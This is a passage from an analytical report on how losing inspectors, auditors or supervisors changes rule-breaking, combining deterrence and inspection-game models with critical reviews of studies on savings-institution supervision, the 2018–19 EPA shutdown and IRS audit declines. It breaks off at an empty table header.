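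OSHA had some protection against this. It added some workplaces to the list because they had reported very low rates or had not replied to its survey, and it checked a random sample of replies against employers' own injury logs. Johnson and colleagues report that these checks found little misreporting, but the checks could not reveal injuries that employers had left out of both the replies and the logs.

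Random examinations also keep a risk model up to date. If a tax agency's past audits found most misreporting among restaurants, a model trained on those audits gives restaurants high risk scores. The agency then audits more restaurants, finds more misreporting there and trains the next model on the results. If builders start to underreport, their scores stay low because the agency has few recent audits of them. The model can still look accurate, because the agency checks its predictions only on the cases it selected. A few random audits of builders would start to correct the error. Harvard Kennedy School's *Can OSHA Inspections Be Made More Effective?* (2016) describes a similar use for random workplace inspections, which would show what kinds of workplace are most dangerous and so improve the next round of targeting.

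Random examinations find less than targeted ones in the short run. If a random inspection achieves a third as much as a targeted one, as in the Gujarat simulations, an agency that makes 10% of its inspections random loses about 7% of its results. The loss is smaller if the random inspections replace its least productive targeted ones.

For a small agency, the harder problem is getting enough random cases to learn from. If the 20-examiner agency sets aside 10% of its examinations after the staff cut, it makes 35 random examinations a year and finds about two false reports, too few to retrain a model. With 200 random examinations it would find about 12, but these would take up 57% of its remaining capacity, compared with 40% before the cut. It could combine several years of results, though older cases are a poorer guide to current behaviour. Or it could give riskier reports a higher chance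 of selection but every report some chance, so that no one who files a false report can be certain of avoiding an examination. It would then have to adjust for those unequal chances when it retrains the model.

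## How the threat of detection changes behaviour

Losing examiners lowers the detection probability, p, so more violators escape. It may also lead more people to break rules, because some obey only while they think an overseer might catch them. Deterrence is the reduction in violations that the prospect of being caught causes, including among people whom no one examines. A 30% fall in p could leave the number of violations unchanged or increase it several-fold, depending on how close people were to breaking the rule.

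### When a violation pays

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice that depends on how likely and how severe the punishment is. Public spending on police and courts helps determine how likely it is. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review by Sandmo, compares hiding income to buying a risky asset, because the taxpayer gains if the tax authority doesn't notice and loses money if it does.

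Suppose that a violation brings a gain of g if no one discovers it. If someone does, the violator has to give up the gain and also loses F. The average result of violating is then

(1 − p)g − pF.

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, violates whenever this is above zero, which happens when

p < g/(g + F).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the threshold is 1/10, so a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter.

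Tax penalties are often much smaller than that. If someone hides $1,000 of tax and the penalty is 20% of the tax evaded, they gain $1,000 if they succeed and lose $200 if they fail. The threshold is 1,000/1,200, or about 83%. Sandmo uses a harsher example, in which an evader pays twice the normal tax on hidden income, and the threshold is still 50%. He puts realistic audit frequencies well below 10%. Even the 6.6% audit rate that the IRS reported for people with incomes of at least $10 million is far below both thresholds.

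When p is 3%, as at the 20-examiner agency, the penalty has to be more than 32 times the gain to deter a risk-neutral person. After the staff cut, when p is 2.1%, it has to be 47 times the gain, or 56 times if the remaining examiners also rush. Economists who followed Becker often recommended very high fines with very little detection, because fines cost little to impose and detection is expensive. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) repeats a joking summary of that advice as "hanging with probability zero". But legislatures set penalties, and they have moral and political reasons to keep them in proportion to the offence.

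Dislike of risk does little to close the gap. Sandmo shows that it affects how much income people hide but not whether they hide any, because the first dollar hidden is too small a bet for caution to matter. Suppose someone has an income of $100,000 and faces a tax rate of 30% and a penalty of 20% of the tax evaded, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income (a standard way to model caution). They would hide something at any p below 83% and everything below 76%. A fall in p from 3% to 2.1% would not change their behaviour, because they would already be hiding all their income.

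Taken literally, the theory predicts that almost everyone evades tax, which its critics consider unrealistic. Sandmo discusses several explanations, and the likely effect of a staff cut depends on which is right.

For many people the probability of detection is close to 1, because employers report their wages directly to the tax authority. Losing auditors barely changes that. People may also believe detection is much more likely than it is, in which case a cut in auditors affects them only once they notice it.

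Others may fear the disgrace of being caught. Disgrace works like a larger penalty F, so it deters less as the chance of detection p falls. To deter evasion at p = 3%, it would have to be about as bad as losing 32 times the tax at stake. That is plausible when someone with a public reputation evades a small sum, but not for a large fraud.

Conscience makes cheating unpleasant whether or not anyone finds out. With a 20% penalty, someone will stay honest if the guilt outweighs about 96% of the tax they would save when p is 3%, or about 98% when p is 1.75%. People who are honest for this reason would hardly respond to a staff cut. Graetz and colleagues call people who report correctly whatever the odds "habitual compliers", and include wage-earners who have little opportunity to cheat.

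### Why a small cut can do nothing or a great deal

Among people who do respond to the odds, a cut changes behaviour only if it takes p across their threshold. The table applies this rule to the 20-examiner agency. Everyone in each row has the same gain and faces the same penalty.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Threshold | Before the cut (p = 3%) | After the cut (p = 2.1%) | After the cut, with hastier work (p = 1.75%) |
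|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.8% | Violate | Violate | Violate |
| 40 | 2.4% | Comply | Violate | Violate |
| 50 | 2.0% | Comply | Comply | Violate |
| 100 | 1.0% | Comply | Comply | Comply |

A cut in oversight makes everyone start misbehaving at once if the penalty is between 25 and 100 times the gain from misbehaving. The cut has no effect at 25 times the gain, because the penalty was already too small to deter people, or at 100 times, because it is still large enough to deter them after the cut.

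People differ in what they stand to gain from a violation, so violations rise gradually as the chance of detection, p, falls, rather than all at once. If the penalty is $100,000 for everyone, a violation is worthwhile for anyone who would gain more than about $3,090 at p = 3%, or about $2,150 at p = 2.1%. If possible gains are spread evenly from zero to $10,000, the cut raises the share of people who violate from 69% to 79%. But if they are spread evenly between $2,000 and $3,000, no one violates before the cut and about 86% do so afterwards. The same loss of staff can therefore have very different effects in two industries that face the same penalty. To predict the effect, an agency would need to know how many people are close to the threshold, which it can't learn from its record of violations found.

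Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give an example in which an agency does best by auditing barely enough to deter false claims. Half of the applicants for a benefit qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4. If the agency audits a share p of claims, a false claim yields 2 − 4p on average, compared with 1 for an honest claim. Everyone therefore claims the larger payment when the audit rate is below 25%, and everyone is honest when it is above. As the rate crosses 25%, the agency's net benefit, after payments and audit costs, jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9. Audits beyond that point only add costs, so the agency does best just above 25%, where it has no margin for a further cut.

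### When the agency responds too

The threshold rule takes p as given, but agencies also adjust how much they examine based on what they expect to find. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources and someone with a reason to break the rules each choose their best response to the other. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces these models to arms control work in the 1960s.

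In Graetz and colleagues' model of tax reporting, each taxpayer has either a high or a low income and reports one or the other. The tax agency sees only the report when it decides whether to audit, and an audit always reveals the true income.

Suppose 1,000 people have low incomes and report them honestly, and another 500 have high incomes and are willing to lie if it pays. Claiming a low income saves a high earner $10,000 in tax. If an audit reveals the lie, the taxpayer owes the $10,000 plus a $10,000 fine. Each audit costs the agency $2,000.

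Falsely reporting a low income is profitable on average if the agency audits fewer than half of low-income reports. An undetected lie saves the filer $10,000 in tax (g) and a detected one brings a $10,000 fine (F), so the threshold is g/(g + F) = 10,000/20,000. Auditing is profitable on average if more than 10% of those reports are false, because an audit costs $2,000 and brings in $20,000 from a false report but nothing extra from a true one.

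Neither complete honesty nor complete dishonesty can last. If all 500 people told the truth, audits would find nothing, so the agency would stop auditing and lying would become safe. If all 500 lied, a third of low-income reports would be false and the agency would audit every one, so no one would gain by lying. Neither side has a reason to change once about 111 of the 500 lie, which makes 10% of the 1,111 low-income reports false, and the agency audits half of them, or about 556. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because each side mixes its two options in fixed proportions.

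If an audit costs A, the agency audits a share g/(g + F) of low-income reports, and a share A/(g + F) of those reports are false. A higher audit cost therefore raises the share of false reports but leaves the share audited unchanged. If an agency loses its best staff and inexperienced auditors take longer, each audit might cost $3,000 instead of $2,000. Audits would then pay only when at least 15% of reports are false. The number of false reports would rise from 111 to 176, and the number of audits would rise slightly, to 588. The chance of an audit would stay at 50%, so audit rates alone would not show that enforcement had weakened.

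### Spare capacity and binding limits

This outcome depends on the agency being able to do as many audits as it wants. Suppose it has enough staff for 1,000 a year. It does only 556, and it can lose a quarter of its staff without any effect on behaviour. With 750 audits, it could still examine half of the 1,500 taxpayers even if every one reported a low income, so lying could not push the audit rate below 50%.

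If the agency's capacity falls to 500 audits, the threat no longer deters lying. As soon as anyone lies, there are more than 1,000 low-income reports and the agency can't audit half of them, so all 500 people with high incomes gain by lying. The agency audits 500 of the 1,500 low-income reports and finds 167 false ones, three times as many as before, but it misses 333, compared with 56 before. Audits have fallen by only 10%, from 556 to 500, while false reports have more than quadrupled.

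Between 556 and 750, either outcome can last. The agency has enough staff for the audits it carries out when 111 people lie, but not enough to deter people if all 500 lie. Its unused capacity makes the threat of detection credible, even though it looks like waste in the annual accounts.

Growth in the number of potential violators uses up the same spare capacity. Graetz and colleagues find that when capacity is ample, an increase in the number of people willing to cheat does not increase the total amount of cheating. If another 500 high-income taxpayers in the example became willing to lie, there would still be 111 false reports, because each willing taxpayer would lie less often. But the agency would need capacity for 1,000 audits instead of 750 to be sure of deterring them all. Graetz and colleagues warn that their result may fail if the growth makes an ample budget binding.

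Graetz and colleagues call it disturbing that when the audit budget is binding, everyone who can gain by cheating typically does. They think this is largely because their model allows only two incomes, so people must be either completely honest or completely dishonest. Reinganum and Wilde analysed a model with a range of incomes and found that a tighter budget lowered the audit rate at every reported income and led people to hide more, but the change was gradual. A tax agency may also be able to move staff from other work into audits, in which case its audit budget would not be binding.

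### Do higher penalties reduce violations?

A government with too few examiners might raise penalties to compensate. Under the threshold rule, this should deter more people, but in some inspection games higher penalties reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged.

If the agency with ample staff values each false report it finds at $20,000, whatever the fine, then doubling the fine doesn't make anyone more honest. When the legislature doubles the fine to $20,000, auditing a third of reports is enough to deter lying, because 10,000/30,000 is a third. But the agency still finds audits worthwhile only when at least 10% of reports are false, so 111 people still lie. The agency saves money by cutting its audits from 556 to 370.

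The result depends heavily on the agency's goal. Graetz and colleagues obtain it for an agency that cares only about how much unreported income it discovers, after audit costs. If the agency also counts fines as revenue, a larger fine makes each audit more valuable, so it is willing to audit when a smaller share of reports are false. Doubling the fine then lowers false reports from 111 to 71 and audits from 556 to 357.

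The result also assumes that the agency can cut its audits when they no longer pay for themselves, but an understaffed agency already does fewer than it would like. When the agency can do only 500 audits, all 500 high-income taxpayers lie. Tripling the original fine to $30,000 lowers the threshold to 25%, which the agency can meet even if everyone reports a low income, and false reports fall from 500 to 111. A small increase in the fine would have achieved nothing, because the threshold would have stayed above the 33% of reports that the agency can audit.

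An agency that can commit itself in advance does better still. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector who commits to a random schedule. The person being inspected then obeys the law for as long as inspections remain, but sometimes violates it under the same schedule without the commitment. In the tax example, an agency that promised to audit slightly more than half of low-income reports would make all 500 people honest. It would then have to spend about $1 million a year on audits that found nothing. Graetz and colleagues doubt that taxpayers would believe such a promise, since the agency would gain by breaking it once the returns were in. A legal duty to examine, such as the one that covers American banks, is harder to abandon.

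Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties never do harm when an agency is able to commit. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rate and spend less without changing anyone's behaviour. In their simulations, the best audit rates fell as penalties rose. Even an agency that can commit may therefore use higher penalties mainly to save on audits.

### Congestion

Violators can also protect one another by keeping the overseer busy. If an agency can recognise violations but has time to pursue only K cases a year, and there are V violators, each faces a detection probability of

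p = K/V

as long as V is larger than K. Every additional violator lowers the risk for all the others.

If people are deterred only when violators face at least a 10% chance of being pursued, an agency that can pursue 50 cases deters them until the number of violators passes 500. If the agency loses 40% of its capacity and can pursue only 30 cases, it deters them only until the number passes 300.

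In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 100 violate whatever the risk, p, and the other 900 violate only if p is below 10%. The table shows the risk to each violator at different levels of violation.

| Cases the agency can pursue | 100 violators | 400 violators | 1,000 violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 30 | 30% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 110 | 100% | 27.5% | 11% |

With capacity for 50 cases, there are two stable outcomes. If only the 100 determined firms violate, the risk is 50% and no one else joins them. If all 1,000 violate, the risk is 5% and no one has a reason to stop. Cutting capacity to 30 makes the first outcome more fragile, though it doesn't end it by itself, since a 30% risk is still enough to deter the other firms. Suppose a recession pushes the number of violators up to 400 for a year. With 50 cases, the risk is 12.5%, and the extra 300 firms return to compliance.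 With 30 cases, it is 7.5%, so the remaining firms start to violate as well.

Replacing the lost staff would not restore compliance, because once all 1,000 firms violate, 50 cases give each firm only a 5% risk of being pursued. The agency would need to pursue more than 100 cases, over twice its original capacity, to make complying the better choice again. Once firms complied, it could return to 50. Alternatively, the government could raise the penalty from 9 times the gain to more than 19 times, which would lower the risk needed for deterrence to below 5%. The agency could also concentrate its 50 cases on 400 of the firms, raising their risk to 12.5%, and move on to others once those firms complied. This works only if it keeps enough capacity to pursue firms that relapse.

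Recovery is easier when firms differ. Suppose their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and no firm violates regardless of the risk. With capacity for 30 cases, violations settle at almost none if they start below 184, or at about 816 if they start above it. If the agency returns to 50 cases after violations have reached 816, they fall towards 500, and any capacity above 50 eventually eliminates them. The staff cut still does lasting damage, but the agency can repair it without doubling its original size.

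Graetz and colleagues found that economists had largely ignored congestion. Some surveys found that people are more likely to cheat on their taxes if they know others who do, which researchers usually explained by psychology or social norms. Congestion could also explain it, because people whose neighbours cheat may correctly conclude that the tax agency is too busy to reach them. Congestion also makes crime statistics harder to interpret. Places with more crime often punish a smaller share of it. This could be because weak punishment causes crime, but Nagin pointed out in the 1970s that it could also be because prisons have limited space.

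Congestion depends on how an agency chooses which reports to examine. If it chooses at random, p depends on the total number of reports, not on how many are false. The 20-examiner agency therefore catches 3% of violators whether there are 1,000 or 2,000 of them, provided it has time to follow up each case. Good targeting raises p, but each additional violator then lowers it for the others. With perfect targeting, the agency would examine only false reports and catch 30% of 1,000 violators, but only 15% of 2,000.

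### A minimum audit budget

Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget no way of choosing audits can rule out mass misreporting. They model a programme that pays more to people in higher categories, such as a benefit with several levels. The agency announces how it will audit each category, and may vary its audits with the number of claims it receives. Applicants then choose what to claim. Where several outcomes are possible, the theorem assumes that applicants end up in the one that is worst for the agency.

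The minimum depends on the number of applicants, n, and on a ratio β:

β = (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

If the agency can carry out at most nβ audits, a stable outcome is for everyone to claim the highest payment, whatever audit policy the agency adopts within its budget. When all n people make that claim, the agency's B audits are spread across them, so each faces an audit risk of at most B/n. People entitled to the second-highest payment have the least to gain from a false claim, so if this risk is too low to deter them, it is too low to deter anyone entitled to less.

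A hypothetical programme has 10,000 applicants, of whom half qualify for $1,000, 30% for $1,500 and 20% for $2,000. The penalty for a false claim is $5,000, so β is 500/5,000, or 10%, and the minimum is 1,000 audits. Keeping everyone honest takes only 700 audits when all claims are true, because the agency has to audit 20% of the 2,000 claims for $2,000 and 10% of the 3,000 claims for $1,500. An agency with a budget for 1,200 audits therefore appears to have 500 to spare.

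If a 30% cut reduces the agency's budget to 840 audits, it can still carry out the 700. But if everyone claimed $2,000, it could audit only 8.4% of them, too few to deter false claims. The agency also falls below the minimum if its budget stays at 1,200 audits while the number of applicants rises by 43% to 14,300, which raises the minimum to 1,430. Above the minimum, the agency can prevent this outcome by promising to spend its whole audit budget on the highest category if too many people claim it. If enough people qualify for the higher payments, though, it may still have too few audits to keep everyone honest.

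Under the theorem, mass misreporting can persist below the minimum, but it won't necessarily begin. Applicants who start out honest may stay honest, since the first to lie would face a high risk. The theorem assumes that every audit reveals the truth and that applicants form a continuous mass, in which no single person affects the totals. Das and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of applicants is finite or audits are sometimes wrong. If audits in the example detected only 60% of false claims, the same reasoning would put the minimum at about 1,670 audits instead of 1,000.

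## What happened when oversight was withdrawn

A cut in oversight could leave people's behaviour unchanged, make it gradually worse or change it all at once. To learn which happens, researchers need to observe people or firms before and after a cut, ideally alongside similar ones that kept their overseers. Few cuts allow a fair comparison, since agencies may withdraw from firms they consider safe, or lose funding after a recession that also changed how firms behave. The most useful cases are those where an agency lost capacity for reasons unrelated to the firms it oversaw.

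### Two supervisors for almost 500 savings institutions

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings institutions, which took deposits and lent mainly for homes. In 1983 the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of the 11 who stayed with the bank were field supervisors. These two shared almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles, whereas later in the decade a supervisor normally had no more than three institutions.

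*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses the move as a natural experiment. The bank's official reason for moving was to be near a major airport, and the condition of local savings institutions played no part in the decision. The rules also stayed the same, so any change in behaviour should come from weaker supervision.

The district mainly lost supervisors, who could judge what a loan was worth, demand corrections and press an institution's directors to change course. Examiners, who worked for a separate federal office, checked the books for technical breaches but could not judge a loan's worth or demand corrections. The industry had lobbied for those limits, according to an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017). Examinations also fell by 28% per institution in the year after the move, and most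 of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days. In fiscal 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% nationally. Coverage therefore fell, and sensitivity probably did too.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared about 170 federally chartered institutions in the district with those in the rest of the country, from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They measured the share of assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could do business the institutions themselves could not. Recent laws had given savings institutions more freedom to make these investments, which were riskier than home loans. At the end of 1982, these investments made up 9.8% of assets in the district and 7.3% elsewhere.

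Over the whole period after the move, the share rose by an average of 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, depending on which other differences the researchers adjusted for. The gap widened over time and exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's institutions also grew 15% to 21% faster than others.

They appeared to become safer. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to institutions elsewhere. But the rise came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses on assets they had sold, which the rules let them count as capital. Without those items, capital fell by about 1 percentage point, and total net worth had been only 3.9% of assets to begin with.

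Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26% in other districts. That implies about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's deposit insurance fund. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the link between risky assets and failure was the same in this district as in others.

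Insolvent institutions also stayed open longer. Among those that failed, the odds of having had less than the required 3% capital a year earlier were about three times as high in the district as elsewhere. Each failure in the district cost the insurance fund a share of the institution's assets at least 30 percentage points higher than elsewhere.

Counts of bank failures can be misleading because supervisors decide when to close a bank. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied American banks whose examinations alternated between state examiners and stricter federal ones. Banks that happened to get the stricter examiners early in the 2008 financial crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail. Their supervisors closed them about a year sooner, at a lower cost to the insurance fund. Supervision can therefore prevent failures by discouraging risk in good times,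 but make them happen sooner once a bank has made its losses. If failures fall soon after a staff cut, the reason may be that nobody is closing insolvent banks.

### Could the Texas property boom explain it?

The district included Texas and Louisiana, where oil money had fed a property boom, so its institutions might have lent more on property anyway. To check this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Neither state produced much oil, yet the risky share rose by about 5 points more in Arkansas. Leaving Texas out of the national comparison made almost no difference.

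Kandrac and Schlusche also ran the same test on commercial banks of similar size and lending, which had different supervisors. If regional conditions had caused the extra risk, the district's banks should have taken it on too, but their risky lending barely changed relative to banks elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche describe the estimates for banks as a thousandth the size of those for savings institutions. They probably mixed up the units, since the tiny margins of error suggest that the bank figures are fractions and the others are percentages. If so, the banks' risky share rose by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, about a tenth as much as at savings institutions. That still supports the conclusion that regional conditions did not cause the extra risk, but less strongly.

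The study's main weakness is that it covers only one event in one district. The margins of error are calculated as if each county were independent evidence, but anything else that affected only this district's savings institutions after 1983 would affect all its counties together. The evidence on the cost of failures is weaker than that on risk-taking, because it covers failures up to 1990, by which time oil prices had fallen. Bank failures in the district were no more expensive than average, but a property slump would hurt savings institutions, which lent mainly on property, more than banks.

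In 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort, and examinations more than tripled from 1985. Many institutions had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff referred more than 500 cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visitors arrived, and it later declined, even though the visitors knew nothing about the local institutions. They could not undo the loans already made, many of which went bad.

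### When the supervisor moves farther away

A milder change in bank supervision had similar effects. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) examines 11 local offices that American bank regulators closed between 2004 and 2011. Another office of the same regulator took over each closed office's banks, so the banks were still supervised, but from farther away.

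Three federal regulators divide American banks among them, so two banks in the same county can have different supervisors. Lim and colleagues compared small banks whose regulator had closed its nearest office with banks in the same county whose regulator had not closed one. Both groups faced the same local economy, so this comparison is closer than the one between Dallas and the rest of the country. The condition of the affected banks did not predict the closures. Regulators tended to close the offices nearest to a regional headquarters that was losing work.

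Banks whose supervisory office closed increased lending by 6% to 10%, especially in riskier categories such as commercial property. A standard measure of how close a bank is to exhausting its capital worsened by 19% to 32% of its average. The changes began after the closures and were larger where the new supervisory office was farther away. These banks also set aside less money for bad loans and paid more to shareholders. Those that had lost an office before the 2008 crisis had larger loan losses and were more likely to fail during it.

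The researchers could not see which office supervised each bank, so they assumed it was the nearest one belonging to the right regulator. They pieced together many office locations from archived web pages. The comparison does not show what a closure changed inside the regulator. Examiners may have visited less often or known less about local borrowers. They may also have given less useful advice, since the affected banks earned lower returns for the risks they took.

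### Thirty days without federal environmental inspectors

Banks adjust their lending over months or years, but a power station can change its emissions within a day. *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) studies coal-fired power stations during the 35-day US government shutdown of 2018–19. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had enough money for an extra week, then sent most of its staff home for 30 days, from 29 December to 27 January. Fewer than 1,000 of its more than 14,000 employees kept working.

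The shutdown affected every American plant at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The researchers instead compared each plant with itself on the same dates in the previous five winters, after adjusting for weather and electricity output. An earlier draft, *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020), describes the method and covers about 200 plants.

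Equipment in the chimneys continuously records sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and it kept running during the shutdown. No such equipment recorded particulates (fine particles of soot and ash), so the researchers used satellite measurements of haze within three kilometres of each plant. During the 30 days, the haze was 15% to 20% thicker than expected, while the two gases showed no detectable change. The haze was back to its expected level in the 57 days after EPA staff returned.

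The same plants behaved differently for different pollutants, so a general rise in activity cannot easily explain the result. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides showed no detectable change, but the 95% margin of error in the draft's main estimates allows for rises of up to about 11% for sulphur dioxide and up to 4–5% for nitrogen oxides.

The 15% to 20% rise was in haze near the plants, not in the plants' own emissions. If a plant normally produced a fifth of the haze around it, its emissions would have had to rise by roughly 75% to 100%. That could happen without any equipment being switched off completely, because a plant's emissions double if a filter that normally catches 99% of the particles catches 98% instead.

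Zhang and colleagues inferred this by elimination, as nobody observed the plants doing it. They found no sign in carbon dioxide emissions that plants had switched to cheaper coal, and the plants seemed to generate electricity as efficiently as before. In the 2020 draft, they conclude that plants turned off their particulate controls. In the published version, they more cautiously describe a temporary reduction.

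The satellite data are the weakest part of the evidence. The satellite detects particles from every source in the area, and clouds and snow left usable readings for only about 18% of the days on which plants reported gas emissions that winter. Any other nationwide change that made the air near coal plants hazier during those 30 days would also look like an effect of the furlough. Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* reports that the researchers recommend more continuous monitoring. Their results support this for pollutants that instruments can measure reliably, but the study did not compare the cost of instruments with the cost of inspectors.

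### Falling audit rates and misreporting

Unlike a shutdown, a decline in tax audits is gradual and hard for taxpayers to see. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, studied the fall in the IRS's audit rate for individuals from 1% in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014. The study is a working draft marked not for quotation or citation, so its figures are provisional.

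The study measures misreporting from IRS audits of a random sample of returns for tax years 2006 to 2015, so it counts only what examiners found. The researchers divided taxpayers into 12 categories by income and type of return, then tested whether people misreported more when the audit rate for their category had been lower three years earlier.

The table gives the estimated effect of raising the audit rate by one percentage point, averaged across returns with that kind of item. The model assumes that a fall has the opposite effect.

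| Item on the return | What the IRS learns from others | Change in misreporting per return |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employers report them and withhold tax | $36 less |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and benefits | Payers report most of it | No clear change |
| Partnership income, capital gains and alimony | Payers report some of it | $447 less |
| Self-employment, rent and farm income | Little or nothing | $392 less |
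| Deductions and exemptions | Little or nothing | $95 more |
| Tax credits | Little or nothing | $95 more |

Most of these results fit the idea that audits matter where the IRS has no other way of checking. If the audit rate fell by half a percentage point, the average return would have about $18 more in misreported wages, but about $200 more in misreported self-employment, rent or farm income. The last two rows do not fit, and Plumley and colleagues suggest that people who report income more honestly under the threat of an audit make up for it by overstating deductions and credits.

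Each dollar spent on audits brings in an estimated $3.40 or so from the people audited and another $5 to $20 from everyone else. By the same method, the drop in audits between 2009 and 2012 saved $211 million but lost at least $1.8 billion in revenue. Most earlier studies of the whole taxpayer population also found large indirect effects, from 2 to 11 times the direct revenue.

### Do steep cuts do disproportionate harm?

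Plumley and colleagues go further and claim that steep budget cuts do disproportionately more harm than modest ones. They base this on the indirect revenue from each audit dollar, which was about $4 in 2006 to 2010 and about $21 in 2011 to 2015, when taxpayers were responding to the years of steep decline.

This does not show that the size of the cut made the difference, because the researchers did not compare steep and modest cuts made in the same period. Their model also has no year effects, terms that remove anything that changed for all taxpayers in a given year, so the estimated effect of audits may include the effects of an economic recovery or a change in how people file. Plumley and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of IRS enforcement also fell more sharply in the later period.

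The study leaves out year effects because it relies on changes over time to estimate the effect of audits. But audit rates also changed differently across groups. After 2008, the rate fell by almost 80% for people with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million and no self-employment, while it rose by 12% for people with a very small business. A model with year effects could have compared groups like these, though its estimates would have been less precise.

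The estimated return also depends on the choice of lag, and falls to about $3 if taxpayers respond to the audit rate of two years earlier instead of three. For self-employment, rent and farm income, the estimate changes from $392 less misreporting to $35 more, which is indistinguishable from zero. This category has the most misreporting and is the main source of the large return in the later period. The draft gives two-year results only for the whole decade, so it is unclear whether the figure of $21 would hold with a two-year lag.

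Other estimates are unstable too. A higher audit rate is associated with more overstatement of deductions in the first half of the decade but less in the second. The study is reasonable evidence that some taxpayers misreport more when audits decline, but weak evidence that the harm grows faster as cuts deepen.

### Companies and tax agency budgets

Large companies might respond to IRS budget cuts faster than individuals because they employ tax specialists who can follow the agency's budget. *Companies Undertake More Aggressive Tax Positions When IRS Budget is Cut* (Bramwell, 2024) describes a study of 10,992 companies from 2011 to 2021, which found that they took more aggressive tax positions when they expected budget cuts to reduce scrutiny. The researchers looked at changes in the rate of tax each company actually paid and in its "uncertain tax benefits", meaning savings that the tax authority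 might reject. They used the IRS's forecast budget instead of past audit rates, according to the American Accounting Association.

The sample is large, but the IRS has only one budget a year, and it applies to every company. The study therefore covers only about eleven budgets and has no group of companies that escaped the cuts. The corporate tax rate also fell from 35% to 21% in 2018, which reduced the tax companies paid regardless of how they viewed IRS enforcement. The researchers adjusted for other influences, but with so few budgets it is hard to be sure they removed them all.

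Raw trends are even weaker evidence. *Washington Post Confirms that Corporations Are Bolder than Ever* (Wamhoff, 2021) cites the newspaper's finding that uncertain tax benefits rose by 43% between 2010 and 2020, from $164 billion to $235 billion. Over the same decade, the audit rate for the largest corporations fell from 98% to 50%. Companies also grew, so some of the increase would have happened without the drop in audits.

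Staff cuts may also affect whether people file tax returns. *Does Taxpayer Assistance Encourage Income Tax Compliance* (2026), a conference paper, examines an 11% cut in the IRS workforce that followed a hiring freeze in 2010. Filings fell by 3.2% more in states with their own income tax than in states without one, according to UConn Today's *New UConn Research Reveals That IRS Staffing Cuts Significantly Impact Taxpayer Filings*. The researchers expected the cut to matter more in income-tax states because people there file two returns, so they need more help and have more to gain from not filing.

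Both groups of states lost IRS staff, so the comparison measures only the extra fall in income-tax states. Those states may also differ in other ways. But the fall was larger where the IRS had lost more staff, which supports the researchers' explanation. Thomson Reuters' *Researchers link IRS staffing cuts, reporting gaps to weaker compliance* reports that the researchers attribute about 2.5 of the 3.2 points to weaker enforcement and 0.7 to poorer service.

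### How long people take to notice

People respond to the risk of detection they believe they face, and that belief can lag behind the true risk. Power station operators knew from the news that federal inspectors had gone home, and the haze around their plants thickened within the month. Managers of savings institutions would have noticed when their supervisor stopped visiting, and their risky lending rose relative to other districts within a year. Taxpayers have less information about their risk, because most never meet an auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, even operators of plants that received extra inspections noticed less than half of the increase.

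The three-year lag in the tax study runs from the tax year under audit to the tax year in which other people respond. Most of it comes from the IRS's own delay rather than the time news takes to spread. Someone who files a 2010 return in spring 2011 may not hear about an audit until late 2013. That person's friends, and other clients of the same tax preparer, can then take the audit into account when they file their 2013 returns a few months later. If that timing still holds, the fall in new IRS audits during 2025 could have begun to affect returns filed in 2026. The IRS would learn this only after auditing a random sample of those returns.

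A temporary cut in oversight can look harmless if behaviour responds to it with a lag. Suppose people respond to the detection probability of three years earlier, and an agency loses staff at the start of 2026 and replaces them all at the start of 2029. Compliance stays normal through 2028, is worse from 2029 through 2031, and recovers in 2032. A year-by-year comparison of staff numbers and compliance would show good compliance while the agency was short of staff and poor compliance after staffing had recovered.

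Companies that read budget forecasts might respond before a cut takes effect. They might also become more careful as soon as the government announces new funding, before the agency has trained anyone.

### What the studies cannot separate

| Who lost oversight | Cut | Response | Speed | When oversight returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
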